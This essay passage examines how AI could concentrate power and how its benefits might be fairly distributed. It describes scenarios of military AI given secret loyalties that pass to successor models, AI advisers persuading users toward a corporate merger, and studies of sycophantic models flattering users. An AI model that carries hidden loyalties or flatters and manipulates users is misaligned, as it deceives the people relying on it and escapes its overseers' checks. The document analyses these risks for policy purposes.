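80,000 Hours focuses on takeovers by people and describes several ways a group could use military AI systems to stage a coup. An army might train its systems to obey a head of state instead of the law. A developer or a foreign spy might give the systems a secret loyalty, so that they behave normally until the person they serve needs them. If those systems helped build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. A group with a large enough lead in hacking could also take control of many systems at once or switch them off.

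None of this has happened, but coups by humans offer some guidance, though it is mixed. A few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize a government, because the plotters persuaded the rest of the army to stay out. Yet mature democracies almost never have coups, and someone who captured one government would still be far from controlling the world.

A company might instead become so rich that governments could no longer restrain it. If it grew faster than everyone else for long enough, it could end up with more than 99% of the world's resources. No company earns even 1% of world output today. A company that started with 1% and grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3% would need about 40 years to reach 99%. If it doubled in size every year, it would still need about 14. Throughout that time, it would have to keep others from copying its technology, taxing it heavily or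 breaking it up. 80,000 Hours calls its economic scenarios quite speculative, which seems right for this one.

Persuasion could make either kind of takeover easier. In a fictional scenario by 80,000 Hours, two AI companies want to merge, and people ask their personal AI advisers what to think. Most of the advisers run on models made by one of the companies, and they argue persuasively for the merger. 80,000 Hours considers interference with people's understanding the least studied part of the problem, and doubts that it would be enough for a takeover by itself. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues support the scenario's assumption that AI can change people's views on policy, but they don't show that it can do so for years or against determined opposition.

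A successful takeover could be unusually hard to reverse. Strikes would achieve little in an automated economy, and an AI-run government could keep following a dictator's wishes after the dictator died.

### Slow adoption, rivals and wide access

Some researchers expect much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation based on work with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. A review in the legal journal Jotwell explains their reasoning with an example from law. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion, which takes much longer. Evidence from programming fits this so far, since agents have increased coding activity much more than software releases. If change takes decades, courts, unions and voters will have time to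 respond.

Slow diffusion is less reassuring about a takeover, because a coup would require AI only in an army, a security service or a leading AI company, and any of these could adopt it faster than the rest of society. 80,000 Hours notes that companies already use some models without releasing them. If these organisations did move faster, slow adoption elsewhere would widen their lead over everyone else.

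Rivals are another obstacle to a takeover, because most people who are powerful today would lose out if somebody else took over and so have strong reasons to prevent it. This makes a takeover by a single company look hard as long as governments and competitors notice in time. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such checks can fail together, because a company can use its wealth to influence politics and public opinion, then use that influence to become wealthier. Rivals also don't necessarily protect ordinary people, since a few companies and governments could keep each other in check for decades without needing the public's consent.

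Wide access to AI could help the public directly. An opposition party, a newspaper or a union with capable AI agents can examine a budget or answer propaganda more quickly. According to a summary of Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, policies that keep AI in a few hands concentrate power and create single points of failure. 80,000 Hours also favours wide access where it is safe, and access for several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors, where it isn't.

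A company that sells access to AI can withdraw it. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with enough computing power can download and run, avoid this problem, but people who want to misuse them can get them too. Wide access also doesn't bring back the power to refuse, because someone with an excellent AI assistant still can't pressure a government by striking if nobody needs her work.

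### Safeguards

If AI replaces the soldiers and officials who could refuse to help with a power grab, one remedy is to build AI that would also refuse. 80,000 Hours suggests training AI to follow the law, and testing the documents that set out how models should behave to make sure they rule out helping with power grabs. Unlike a soldier, such a model could not be coerced by threats to its family, and every copy of it would refuse.

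The uniformity is also a weakness. A hundred officers each decide whether to go along with a plan, but a hundred copies of one model may all decide the same way, and anyone who can retrain the model can remove the refusal from all of them. A model may also not know what it is helping with. An agent told to order fuel for forty lorries may not realise that they will be used to surround parliament, as an officer ordered to surround it would. Obedience to the law doesn't help much either if the law already gives one person command of the machines, or if that person can change the law.

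Kulveit and colleagues argue that making AI systems do what their designers intend will not be enough to keep people from losing influence. It could even make things worse in a coup, because a perfectly obedient system would help the plotters.

Outside evaluators could look for secret loyalties and check who can give a system orders. 80,000 Hours thinks such audits, and better security against tampering inside AI companies, are quite achievable. It also warns that secret loyalties may be hard to find even with rigorous testing, especially if the developer's AI is far better than anything the evaluators have. Evaluators would probably need access to the training process and protection from dismissal if they found something embarrassing.

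Dividing control of the most powerful AI systems can also prevent anyone from directing them alone. Contracts between AI companies and governments could limit what either side can do without the other. Data centres in several democracies would spread the capacity to run AI. Whistleblower protections would help the remaining human employees act as a check on leaders, as large workforces used to do. Stricter government oversight can make a takeover by a company harder, but it can also make a takeover by officials easier. Oversight would therefore be safer if overseers answered to a legislature and the courts as well as to the president. Governments may still give up divided control if they fear that a rival state can act faster without it.

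The main American agreement is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring, the one-page document commits each company to internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an independent external auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. So one company's auditor could be much stricter than another's.

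The signatories have since agreed on deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December. The companies agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor by the end of the year, and minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by that date. The deadlines will make it easier to check whether the companies keep their promises, though the accord is still not law.

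Even if every company complies, the accord addresses a different danger from the one that worries 80,000 Hours. Its controls cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from entering computer systems without authorisation. In a power grab, though, a model might do exactly what an authorised person tells it to. An auditor could confirm that all the controls work and have no reason to check whether one executive can change the model's loyalties. An independent board committee might restrain that executive, but it has no authority over a president who controls military AI.

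Crowell & Moring reports that Illinois requires safety audits, California has created a process for validating AI auditors, and Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent evaluation. A law could also require companies to tell auditors who can change what a model refuses to do and how many people must approve the change.

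## Power that grows faster than judgement

On the committee of ten, giving everyone the same assistant did not change any member's influence. Equal sharing doesn't help in the same way when a tool lets people do more damage. If everyone in a town gets a faster car, nobody gains an advantage over other drivers, but more people may die in crashes. The amount of harm depends on whether people's judgement and goodwill keep up with their power.

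### One in a million, a million times

Suppose a million people gain a capability that could cause a disaster, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one in a given year, through malice or by mistake. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ 63%

Defences that stop nine disasters in ten would lower the chance of a disaster to 9.5%, but ten times as many people with the capability would bring it back to 63%.

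| People with the capability | Chance of a disaster in a year | Chance if defences stop nine in ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

Time has the same effect as numbers. A risk of 9.5% a year adds up to 63% over ten years.

The calculation assumes that each person's chance of causing a disaster is independent of everyone else's. At the opposite extreme, all million people rely on one AI system, and a fault with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring would make every one of them cause a disaster at once. Each person's risk is the same as before, but the chance of any disaster falls from 63% to one in a million. Reality is probably somewhere in between, because attackers copy each other and many people use the same few models.

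The one-in-a-million figure is also invented, and nobody knows the real one. At one in a billion, a million people would have between them only a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a year. Even so, a capability can be safe in nearly everyone's hands and still be dangerous to give to everyone. Society can limit how many people have it, make each of them less likely to cause harm, or improve its defences.

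### Cleverer people or better people

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu focused on making people less likely to cause harm. In 2008, they were writing about drugs, implants and genetic changes that might make people cleverer, but their argument applies to anything that speeds up science. They began with the claim that doing great harm is much easier than doing equally great good. Scientific progress gives small groups, and eventually individuals, the means to kill millions, and cleverer people would bring this about sooner. In a population of billions, a few people are bound to want to use those means. No known way of improving people's morals could prevent this, and one is unlikely to be found soon. They concluded that until one exists, scientific progress makes things worse in one respect, and making people cleverer adds to the danger.

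In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) disputed almost every step of Persson and Savulescu's argument. They had pointed out that a gunman at Virginia Tech killed 32 people in a couple of minutes, and that people can almost never save 32 lives so fast. Harris replied with the example of a passenger on a 2009 flight to Detroit who helped overpower a man with a bomb, and so probably saved about 290 people. He added that vaccines can save millions.

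Persson and Savulescu answered in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011) that people can rescue others only if they are present when those others are already in danger. Most people never are, but most drivers could kill several pedestrians on any day they chose. Eradicating smallpox took a ten-year programme that had to reach every country, but they argued that a deliberate release could kill as many people as eradication saved, and much faster. A life also depends on countless conditions, and removing one can end it, while a rescuer secures only one and the others could still fail.

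Persson and Savulescu seem right that it is easier to harm people than to help them, but little follows from this alone, as their example of driving shows. Millions of drivers could kill someone today, and hardly any will try. Cars are tolerable because a malicious driver can kill only a limited number of people. The argument is much stronger for a weapon that could kill millions, since only one person would have to use it.

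Harris also objected that wickedness is only part of the danger. He cited the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that a global village will have its village idiots. Making people cleverer, rather than kinder, might stop a well-meaning incompetent. Persson and Savulescu agreed that negligence matters and said they had claimed only that moral improvement was necessary, not sufficient. Mistakes matter at least as much with AI. An amateur with good intentions could still cause harm by using an agent to rewrite software that hospitals rely on.

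Delaying cognitive enhancement until people's morals improve also does harm. Harris argued that people will die in the meantime of diseases that cleverer scientists could have learned to treat. Gordon and Ragonese add in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that the delay would threaten the development of moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu replied that they had never asked for a delay. They wanted research into both kinds of enhancement, because finding a way to improve people's morals depends on further scientific progress.

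The two sides therefore disagree less in practice than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both want science to continue. Harris expects moral improvement to come mostly from education and better reasoning, while Persson and Savulescu doubt that these will be enough, because people often know what is right and still don't do it.

Harris's remaining worry was about freedom. He thought there was no virtue in doing what one must, so people need the "freedom to fall". Persson and Savulescu answered that a good person who can't bring herself to do something terrible is no less free than someone who can. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, adds that Harris has to explain why the freedom to do wrong is worth more than good behaviour.

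Part of this dispute doesn't arise with AI, because a developer can restrict the tool without changing the person. A model that refuses to help with a weapon doesn't change its user's motives. The user may then look for a model that doesn't refuse, so the restriction works only as long as such models are hard to get.

### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considers what would happen if a restriction of this kind were impossible. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks we have avoided drawing one only by luck, and we could not un-invent it if we did.

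He illustrates this with an alternative history of nuclear weapons. Suppose the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in 1933 that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If the government banned physics research, people would try to guess the reason, and some would succeed. Real nuclear weapons need materials that are very hard to produce, and only nine states have such weapons.

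Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation moves far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, and the world can't reliably solve problems that need every state to cooperate. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half lasting over a decade.

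Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis would be hard to refute because it has no date attached. However many harmless balls people draw, the next one could still be black. It is therefore more useful for thinking about particular technologies than as a forecast.

It also shows the limits of improving people's morals. If one attacker is enough to cause a disaster, a treatment that reforms 99% of potential attackers might only postpone it. Bostrom thinks general protection against a weapon this easy to make would require real-time surveillance of everyone in the world. But such a system would give whoever runs it more power over everyone else than any government has had.

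Less drastic measures could give partial protection against some dangers. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in some biological laboratories, licences for amateurs, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that people don't buy their own machines. Companies that offer AI as an online service can work similarly, since they can refuse requests or close accounts.

### What flattery does to judgement

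AI could make its users more careful or less careful. One reason to worry that it will make them less careful is sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 leading models with people who gave advice. On average, the models approved of what users had done 49% more often than the people did. The study also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time. They also approved of 47% of statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

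Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In one, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with either a flattering model or one that agreed less readily. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their behaviour. In the other two experiments, participants imagined a conflict and read a single reply. The effects were larger, and those who read a flattering reply rated themselves 43% to 62% more in the right and were 21% to 28% less willing to repair the relationship.

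The results did not differ significantly when the reply was neutral and machine-like rather than warm, or when participants were told that a person had written it. In the preprint of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also reported that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. This may be how the harm reaches somebody who never used the AI, as the user leaves the conversation reassured and doesn't apologise to the friend or colleague they quarrelled with.

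Participants trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again, so companies have little commercial reason to make their models less flattering. Cheng told Stanford University (2026) that she worries people will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations.

The experiments measured what people said they would do, not whether they apologised. They also compared flattering AI with franker AI, and did not include people who had no AI. So they show that flattery does harm, but not whether talking to an ordinary chatbot leaves people with worse judgement than thinking alone.

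### When people decide with and without AI

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared decisions people made without AI, after chatting with an ordinary model, and after chatting with a model the researchers had told to be more sycophantic. Each of the 1,500 participants made ten decisions, drawn at random from 30 kinds, such as choosing investments, forecasting the stock market, sharing money with a stranger and contributing to a common fund. Before chatting or deciding, they said which way they were leaning.

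The ordinary model was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet it moved people away from that leaning, and the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions became closer by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that AI would push people further apart. The model also raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer.

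The two studies agree about the effect of flattery itself. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the model more sycophantic, it did less to move people away from their initial leaning, although it still didn't push them further apart than using no AI did. They argue that the ordinary model's useful information outweighed its flattery. This is plausible for an investment, where a user may have overlooked something. In a quarrel, the model gets only one side of the story, so it has less useful information to outweigh its flattery.

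The two studies differ more on what users want. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The researchers also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models and found about as much sycophancy on average, with no clear rise over time. People may like the amount of flattery they already get but not want more, which would fit both studies.

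People's choices can become more alike without getting better. Two people who disagree about how much to give a stranger can both move towards the middle, and the stranger may get no more than before. Only the tasks with correct answers show an improvement, and it is small. Evidence from real businesses is also mixed, since the Kenyan entrepreneurs who had been doing badly did worse with an AI adviser.

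A small average improvement is also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. In the million-person example, making 999,999 people slightly wiser hardly helps if a model encourages the one who is about to do something terrible. Developers therefore need to test how models respond to people with dangerous plans, as well as how much they help a typical user.

### Tools built to improve judgement

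Tools designed mainly to improve decisions might do more than chatbots, which were not designed mainly for that. Forethought's design sketches include "guardian angels" that warn people when they are about to do something they might regret, coaches that question a user's reasoning, and records of how reliable a speaker has been on a topic. Another tool would let anyone get a forecast as easily as they can find a web page with a search engine.

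Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that the order in which tools arrive matters. AI that can screen for new pathogens is much more useful if it arrives before AI that can help design them. Even a few months could make a difference. Developers can speed up a useful tool on their own, but slowing down a dangerous one often requires other people to agree.

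*Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, a talk by the head of Elicit, which sells AI research tools, distinguishes raising the floor, or helping everyone reason better, from raising the ceiling, or understanding things that no human does now. Raising the floor seems more important for preventing accidents, because the least careful person with a dangerous capability may cause the disaster. A higher ceiling could help defenders find threats that no human would notice. But according to the speaker, users can easily talk today's models out of their own estimates. A careless person who wants approval could do the same to a guardian angel.

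80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* argues that helping people understand the world and work together is usually good for humanity if most people mean well. It argues that truly malicious people are uncommon, and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding, poor foresight or failed cooperation.

That is a reasonable view of everyday decisions, but the exceptions can do enough damage to outweigh the benefits. Suppose a forecasting tool prevents 1,000 accidents that would have killed ten people each, but helps one attacker kill 20,000 people. Even though nearly everyone who used it meant well, 10,000 more people died than would have without it. 80,000 Hours accepts that its rule won't hold for every tool and advises developers to consider how people could misuse each one.

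Some tools help careless people much more than malicious ones. A warning that a chemical could leak into a river is useful to a factory manager who hadn't thought of it, but gives a poisoner little new information. A tool for planning complicated projects may help both kinds of people. So the best tools to share widely are probably those that point out harm to other people, while tools that make any plan more likely to succeed need more caution.

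So far, AI tools for improving judgement are mostly designs and early products. Elicit reports that a social media platform has accepted a note written by AI to correct a misleading post. This shows that AI can write such notes, but not that they improved readers' decisions. A trial could give some councils or hospitals a forecasting tool and, a year later, compare their decisions with those of others without it.

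### Who gets a dangerous capability first

A company that doubts its users' judgement can use staged access, releasing a capability that could be misused first, or only, to selected users. In the million-person example, giving it to 1,000 people with the same individual risk would cut the yearly chance of disaster from 63% to 0.1%. But only about one of the 999,000 people left out would have caused a disaster, and the rest lose something useful.

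In 2026, companies faced this choice with models that can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level on OpenAI's own scale of cyber capability. OpenAI released it to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT users and developers within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. According to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

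So most paying customers could use Astra, but not the part that might help them attack or defend a computer network. OpenAI planned to relax some of these limits gradually through a programme called Daybreak. Anthropic had a similar reason for caution with its Claude Mythos models. In its June 2026 system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, it concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

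The case for equipping defenders first is that repairs take time. Suppose an AI system needs ten days to find a flaw in a widely used program, and its maintainers need another 30 days to write a repair and get users to install it. If attackers and maintainers get the system on the same day, attackers have 30 days to use the flaw. If maintainers get it 30 days earlier, attackers have none. Everyone who installs the repair benefits, including people who never had access to the AI system.

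That benefit is smaller for organisations with unusual software. A large bank on the list can check its own systems, while a small hospital with a program nobody else uses has to wait. Attackers who already have good tools may then find the hospital the easiest target.

Staged access can also entrench insiders. A security firm with early access can win customers from one without it, and its staff learn to use the new tools months earlier. An AI company is likely to find it easiest to trust large, well-known firms that are already its customers. 80,000 Hours warns that the most powerful organisations will get better tools by default.

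The objection is weaker when access is brief and people use it mainly to repair software everyone shares. It is stronger when a company keeps extending the first stage, or lets selected customers use the capability to compete with those it left out. A company could reduce the problem by publishing its criteria, setting a date to review them, and reserving places for small hospitals and the volunteers who maintain free software. It could also offer to check outsiders' systems, so that they get the repairs without access to the tool.

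Defenders' head start lasts only until someone else releases a comparable model without the same limits. If rivals are six months behind, defenders have at most six months, and an organisation given access in the fifth month has very little time to repair anything.

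## What a fair distribution would require

Giving defenders a head start deliberately puts some people ahead of others. Even where this makes everyone safer, it leaves open how far ahead anyone may get and what they owe the people behind them. Philosophers and economists have proposed several principles for answering these questions, but the principles conflict even in very simple cases.

Suppose a country has two regions of equal size, north and south, each with an average capability of 10. The government can introduce AI in three ways. A simple assistant for everyone would raise the north to 14 and the south to 12. If companies sold a powerful agent at the market price, the north would rise to 40 and the south to 11, because few southerners could afford it. If northern firms could also use the agent to take over southern businesses, the north would rise to 60 and the south would fall to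 8.

| North and south | Total | Lower figure | Gap | South's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (10, 10) | 20 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| (14, 12) | 26 | 12 | 2 | 46% |
| (40, 11) | 51 | 11 | 29 | 22% |
| (60, 8) | 68 | 8 | 52 | 12% |

In these figures, we assume that one more unit is worth the same to whoever receives it. Parfit makes the same assumption in *Equality or Priority?*, because without it we couldn't ask whether a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. He warns that such figures look more precise than they can be. That is even more true of figures for capability with AI, since nobody knows how to combine a person's understanding, influence and judgement on one scale.

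### The largest total, and who pays

The most cautious principle allows only changes that make no one worse off. Compared with (10, 10), (14, 12) and (40, 11) pass, and (60, 8) fails. But the principle gives no reason to choose between the two that pass. If the country already has one of them, moving to the other would make someone worse off, so whichever came first would stay.

Utilitarians choose (60, 8) because it has the greatest total benefit. The north gains 50, while the south loses only 2. If people could transfer capability like money, the north could give 4 to the south, changing (60, 8) to (56, 12). The south would then do as well as with the simple assistant, and the north would still do better than in either of the other options.

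Under a test named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, a change counts as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never pay that compensation. So (60, 8) passes even if the north pays nothing and the south is left with 8. If the north compensates the south in full, nobody is worse off, so the more cautious principle already allows the change.

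To bring the south from 8 to 11, the north has to deliver 3 units of capability. If half is lost on the way, the north must give 6 and keeps 54. It would do better with (40, 11) only if less than 15% arrived. A bigger problem is probably that money can replace lost income more easily than a lost say in the country's laws. The north may also refuse to compensate the south once it is much stronger, so the south would be wise to agree on the terms while both regions still have 10.

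Northerners might reply that they owe nothing because they earned their gains. Parfit reports Robert Nozick's view that most goods are not up for distribution because particular people already have claims to them. Parfit sets out an argument against such claims. If manna falls from the sky and more of it lands on some people than on others, the lucky ones can hardly say they deserve it. When farmers work equally hard on good and bad soil, the difference in their harvests is also luck, and the same may be true of differences that come from inborn talent. Differences in effort are harder to attribute to luck, though the ability to make an effort may also be a talent.

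Gains from AI come from both luck and effort. The support staff who got an AI assistant months before their colleagues were mostly lucky, while someone who has spent months learning to instruct agents has also worked for the advantage. Parfit argues that showing that an advantage is undeserved only removes an objection to sharing it. It doesn't show that the shares should be equal, because a utilitarian could use the same argument to justify distributing goods wherever they do the most good.

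### Priority to the worse off

John Rawls allowed inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off members of society as much as possible. His rule favours (14, 12), where the south gets the most, even over the more equal (10, 10). But choosing (14, 12) over (40, 11) gives the north 26 fewer units so that the south gets one more, and the choice would be the same if the north stood to get 4,000 instead of 40.

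Rawls put equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity ahead of this rule. If the north's 40 included the power to buy elections, he would have had grounds to reject (40, 11) before looking at how much the south gets.

A less absolute view gives extra weight to the worse off but still counts everyone else. Parfit uses an example from Thomas Nagel, who imagines having one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. The family can move to a city, where the second child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first would flourish. Parfit puts the well-being of the first and second child at 20 and 10 in the city, and at 25 and 9 in the suburb. Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the second child, even though the first has more to gain. He accepts that other considerations could outweigh this urgency.

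The choice then depends on how much extra weight the worse off get. Suppose, for simplicity, that each unit for the south counts as much as a fixed number of units for the north. If that number is below about 6.7, (60, 8) is still the best option. Between 6.7 and 26, the best option is (40, 11), and above 26 it is (14, 12). Anyone who writes a formula for an AI system to add up people's power also has to choose such a weight.

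The Pigou–Dalton principle can be applied without an exact weight. Under it, any transfer from someone better off to someone worse off is an improvement if it doesn't reverse their positions. Moving 5 units from north to south would improve (40, 11) to (35, 16) and (60, 8) to (55, 13). The principle can't rank the three original options, because their totals differ, so no transfer turns one into another. It also gives no reason to take 5 units from the north and throw them away.

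### Having enough, and being able to use it

Harry Frankfurt argued that what matters morally is whether people have enough, not whether they have equal amounts. *Is Harry Frankfurt's "Doctrine of Sufficiency" Sufficient?* (Chung, 2016) interprets "enough" as reasonable contentment, which doesn't depend on comparisons with others and may differ from person to person. If 10 is enough for both people, (14, 12) and (40, 11) are acceptable but (60, 8) is not. If 12 is enough for both, only (14, 12) is acceptable.

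Competition makes the threshold hard to set. Suppose a southerner with a capability of 10 could get a job when northern applicants also had 10. If the northerners now have 40, the southerner may need 30. So the capability someone needs to be content can depend on how much other people have, even if the standard of contentment stays the same.

Amartya Sen objected to judging fairness by what people have, because they differ in what they can do with the same things. A wheelchair user, for example, may need more money than others to get around the same town. Suppose the government arrived at (14, 12) by counting the assistants it planned to hand out, but the assistant works so badly in the south's language that southerners get only a quarter of the expected benefit. Their capability then rises to 10.5 instead of 12, so (40, 11) would be better for them. The Kenyan entrepreneurs are a real example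 of this problem, since they got very different results from the same assistant.

Sharp and colleagues add that people with fewer alternatives are likely to depend more on their agents, which exposes them more to poor quality and interruptions. A measure based on Sen's idea would therefore have to cover what people can still do when the service fails. Two regions might both score 12 on a normal day, but in an outage one might drop to 10 and the other to 6 because people there have stopped learning to do the work themselves.

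Rawls preferred to compare people's shares of primary goods, which a government can distribute without comparing how happy each citizen is. *Artificial Persons* (2026) quotes his description of these goods as "all-purpose means" that citizens need to pursue their own permissible idea of a good life. In the first version of *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp and colleagues suggested that AI agents may be a primary good because people can use them for so many purposes. The August 2026 version makes this the basis of universal basic agency, the proposed entitlement to a good enough agent, and accepts that some people may have better agents or more of them.

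This is closer to Frankfurt's threshold than to Rawls's rule about the worst off. If a capability of 11 includes a good enough agent, (40, 11) satisfies it. Sharp and colleagues do not say how good an agent must be, but they suggest that citizens' assemblies or deliberative polls could help find out which gaps the public would accept.

It isn't obvious that an AI agent belongs on the same list as income. Someone with enough income can buy an agent, and some people choose not to use one for ethical or practical reasons. The case for including agents would be stronger if public offices and employers began to assume that everyone had one, because people would then need one whatever they wanted from life.

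Giving everyone the same number of agents would not guarantee equal shares. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) warns that unfair allocation of resources among agents may lead to unfair distribution among people, but notes that the two don't match exactly, because some agents act for groups and organisations. A southerner with one agent may be dealing with a northerner who has one at home and 500 at work.

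### Domination at (40, 11)

At (40, 11), nobody has less capability than before, but the south may still have lost something. Suppose northern companies now run the platforms where southern shops sell, and can remove any shop without giving a reason. The shops earn slightly more than before, but their owners now hesitate to criticise northern politicians.

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that this kind of domination makes people unfree. In a standard example, a slave with a kind master may do as he likes all day, but only because the master lets him. Pettit calls freedom from such unchecked power non-domination, and the shopkeepers lack it even if no platform ever removes a shop.

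The figures alone can't show whether the north dominates the south. If southern shops can easily switch platforms, or appeal to a court that northerners don't control, a gap of 29 may be harmless. A gap of 2 could be enough for domination if it came from control of the police. But a large gap can weaken these checks. A right to appeal is worth less to a shopkeeper who can write one letter while the platform's agents file 500 pages. So people who care about non-domination have a reason to worry about (40, 11), even if they don't object to unequal shares as such.

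Elizabeth Anderson took a related view in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), arguing that egalitarians should aim to end oppression and enable people to live together as equals, instead of compensating everyone for bad luck. For that, people need enough to take part in society as equal citizens, but they don't need the same amount of everything. On this view, which philosophers call relational equality, (40, 11) would be unjust if officials negotiated with northerners and merely informed southerners of the result.

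Giving southerners more agents might not fix that. Iris Marion Young thought respect, like power, was a relation between people, not something to divide up, as *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) explains. Some theorists think a theory of distribution can cover all of justice. Others trace even unequal incomes to judgements about whose contributions deserve recognition. The paper draws on Nancy Fraser's theory, which treats distribution and recognition as separate parts of justice. This seems right for the south, where people may need both better agents and a rule that officials must answer them.

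Arneson (2014) is sceptical that equal relations are valuable in themselves. He thinks that societies may have found they are better off without certain hierarchies, but that this doesn't show hierarchy is bad apart from its effects. Defenders of social equality still have to explain which social inequalities are bad in themselves, and why. The challenge is fair, but it matters little here. Parfit counts putting some people in the power of others among the bad effects of inequality, and a shopkeeper who is afraid to speak has a complaint whether or not equality is valuable in itself.

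### Taking from the top

The government could close the gap by taking agents away from the north until both regions had 11. Parfit uses cases like this in the levelling-down objection to the view that inequality is bad in itself. People who hold that view have to accept that (11, 11) is better than (40, 11) in at least one way, although the north loses 29 agents and the south gains nothing. Many people find this absurd, especially in his example of blinding the sighted to make them equal to the blind.

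Larry Temkin accepts the conclusion. In a passage quoted in Gustafsson's *Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, he says that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, but that he wouldn't blind anybody, because equality is not all that matters. Parfit (2012) later rejected this kind of defence, arguing that a theory can give the right answer overall and still be unacceptable if it is implausible about what makes an outcome better or worse.

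People can avoid the objection by not treating inequality as bad in itself. Some hold that inequality is unjust only when it involves wrongdoing, and they can say that the south has a claim to be raised to the north's level but no claim to have the north brought down. Parfit points out that many views of this type cover only members of one community, so their holders may not object to a huge gap between two countries. People who give priority to the worse off don't have that problem, and they see nothing good in (11, 11) because it does nothing for the south.

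For positional goods, however, reducing the north's capability may help the south. In *More on Positional Goods*, Harry Brighouse (2004) summarises a paper he wrote with Adam Swift, which argues that levelling down such goods can improve some people's absolute position with respect to other goods. Suppose the two regions share 100 good jobs in proportion to their capability. Southerners get about 22 of them when the capabilities are (40, 11) and 50 when they are (11, 11). *Priority and Position* explains that this can matter even to people who don't value equality, as long as they care how well off people are in absolute terms. Cass likewise discusses how views based on priority or sufficiency can support fairly equal shares of some goods.

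Tyssedal thinks Brighouse and Swift are wrong. He imagines ten people and three attractive jobs, which go to the three with the most education. If the gaps in education shrink but the order stays the same, the same three people get the jobs. If everyone ends up with the same education, there are still only three jobs, and employers have to choose in some other way, which may or may not favour the people who used to come last.

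Both arguments can be right, because they describe different contests. If jobs go strictly by rank and every southerner has 11, cutting every northerner from 40 to 12 does not change who gets them. If extra capability only improves someone's chances, as it did for Ann and Bob, any cut at the top helps those below. Tyssedal considers the possibility of doing better under a new method too slight to count as a benefit. That seems too strict if the new method is a lottery, which would raise the tenth person's chance from zero to 30%. But he is right that other people's chances would fall by the same total amount.

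Levelling down can also do people more harm than good. Brighouse accepts that an unequal distribution may leave some people worse off in terms of one good but better off overall. Southerners might reasonably accept fewer good jobs if better AI made their hospitals much safer. In *Educational Justice, Epistemic Justice, and Leveling Down*, Kotzee (2013) argues that Brighouse and Swift's case fails for education even on its own terms, and that theorists should look more at the benefits of education that don't depend on outranking anyone.

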